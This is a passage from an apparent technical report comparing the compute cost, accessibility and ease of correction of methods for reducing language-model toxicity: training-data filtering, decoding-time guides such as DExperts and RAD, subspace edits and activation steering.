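Scoring the training data takes about 0.5% as much compute as training the model. The guides use more compute than scoring once the model has generated about 70 billion tokens. If the model already exists and filtering its data would mean training it again, the guides use less compute until about 15 trillion tokens.

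Suppose a service has a million daily users and generates 1,000 tokens a day for each, or a billion tokens a day. The guides would have used more compute in total than the filter after about ten weeks, and more than retraining after 41 years. With 100 million daily users, they would pass the filter in less than a day and retraining in about five months. The subspace edit takes less compute than running the guides for 30,000 tokens.

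The result depends heavily on the size of the guides and the classifier. One guide with a billion parameters, called once per token, would use less compute than the filter until the model had generated a trillion tokens, and less than retraining until it had generated 210 trillion. Scoring the corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model would take 38% as much compute as training, so a small classifier like Celadon is a better choice.

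Counting operations also makes guidance look somewhat cheaper than it is. A model writes its tokens one after another, which usually keeps a chip less busy than training does, so each operation tends to take more time and money. The calculation also leaves out the users' prompts, which the guides have to read as well as the answers.

### What a developer, an owner and a customer can do

A developer who has not started training can use any of these methods. Scoring the corpus for toxicity takes little enough compute to be worthwhile even before the developer decides what to remove. The developer can then try different thresholds on small models without running the classifier again, and reuse the scores for later models trained on the same text.

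Replacing the text a filter discards may cost far more than running the filter. To end up with 10 trillion tokens, a developer has to collect about 12 trillion if the filter keeps 85% of them, like DeepMind's mildest, or about 45 trillion if it keeps 22%, like the strictest. That much good text may not exist, especially in smaller languages.

A company that downloads an open model, or anyone else who has only the finished weights, can't filter the original training data. Of the remaining options, a subspace edit takes the least computation and adds none when the model runs, while activation steering adds very little. The company can also train the model further on harmless text. Liu and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with 63 million tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the calculation above, training on that many tokens would take about 1/160,000 of the operations used in the original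 training.

A customer who reaches the model through a company's interface has fewer choices. If the interface accepts and returns only text, the customer can use an output filter but none of the other methods in the table. Companies usually charge by the token, so a customer who asks for four versions of an answer pays for the output of all four.

Customers can use DExperts and RAD if the interface also returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, as the experiment with GPT-3 showed. Troshin and colleagues note that some companies restrict this information for safety reasons. Customers with access still need a guide that splits text into the same tokens as the main model. Their program also has to choose each token and send it back before requesting the next, so a 20-token continuation takes 20 requests.

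Although Saglam and Kalogerias present TIDE as suitable for models whose inner workings are hidden, it cannot be used through a text-only interface, because it has to feed altered embeddings into the model. It does not need access to the weights or logits.

### Correcting a mistake

Suppose users complain that a model avoids writing about gay people because its safeguard relies on a classifier that treats the word "gay" as toxic. If the safeguard is guidance, the operator can weaken it or turn it off within minutes, for everyone or only for the affected users.

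Turning guidance down also lets more real abuse through, so the lasting fix is to correct the labels and rebuild the guide. Rebuilding takes between a few minutes and most of a day for DExperts. SASA would require running its two million comments through the main model again. At about 65 tokens per comment, this would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, about a thousandth of the computation needed to score the corpus.

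An edit to the weights is also easy to reverse if the developer has kept a copy of the original model. The developer can correct the pairs or choose different directions, then edit the original again in seconds or minutes, although testing the new version takes longer. If the model is open, people who have downloaded the faulty version will keep using it until they replace it.

A mistake in a training-data filter takes the longest to fix, partly because it may not show until the model has finished training. The developer then has to recover the discarded documents and train the model on them, though not necessarily from scratch. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a billion recovered tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-thousandth as many as the original run. But the recovered text would also bring back some of the toxicity that the filter had removed, and apparently no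 one has tested how well such late training repairs the gaps left by a filter.
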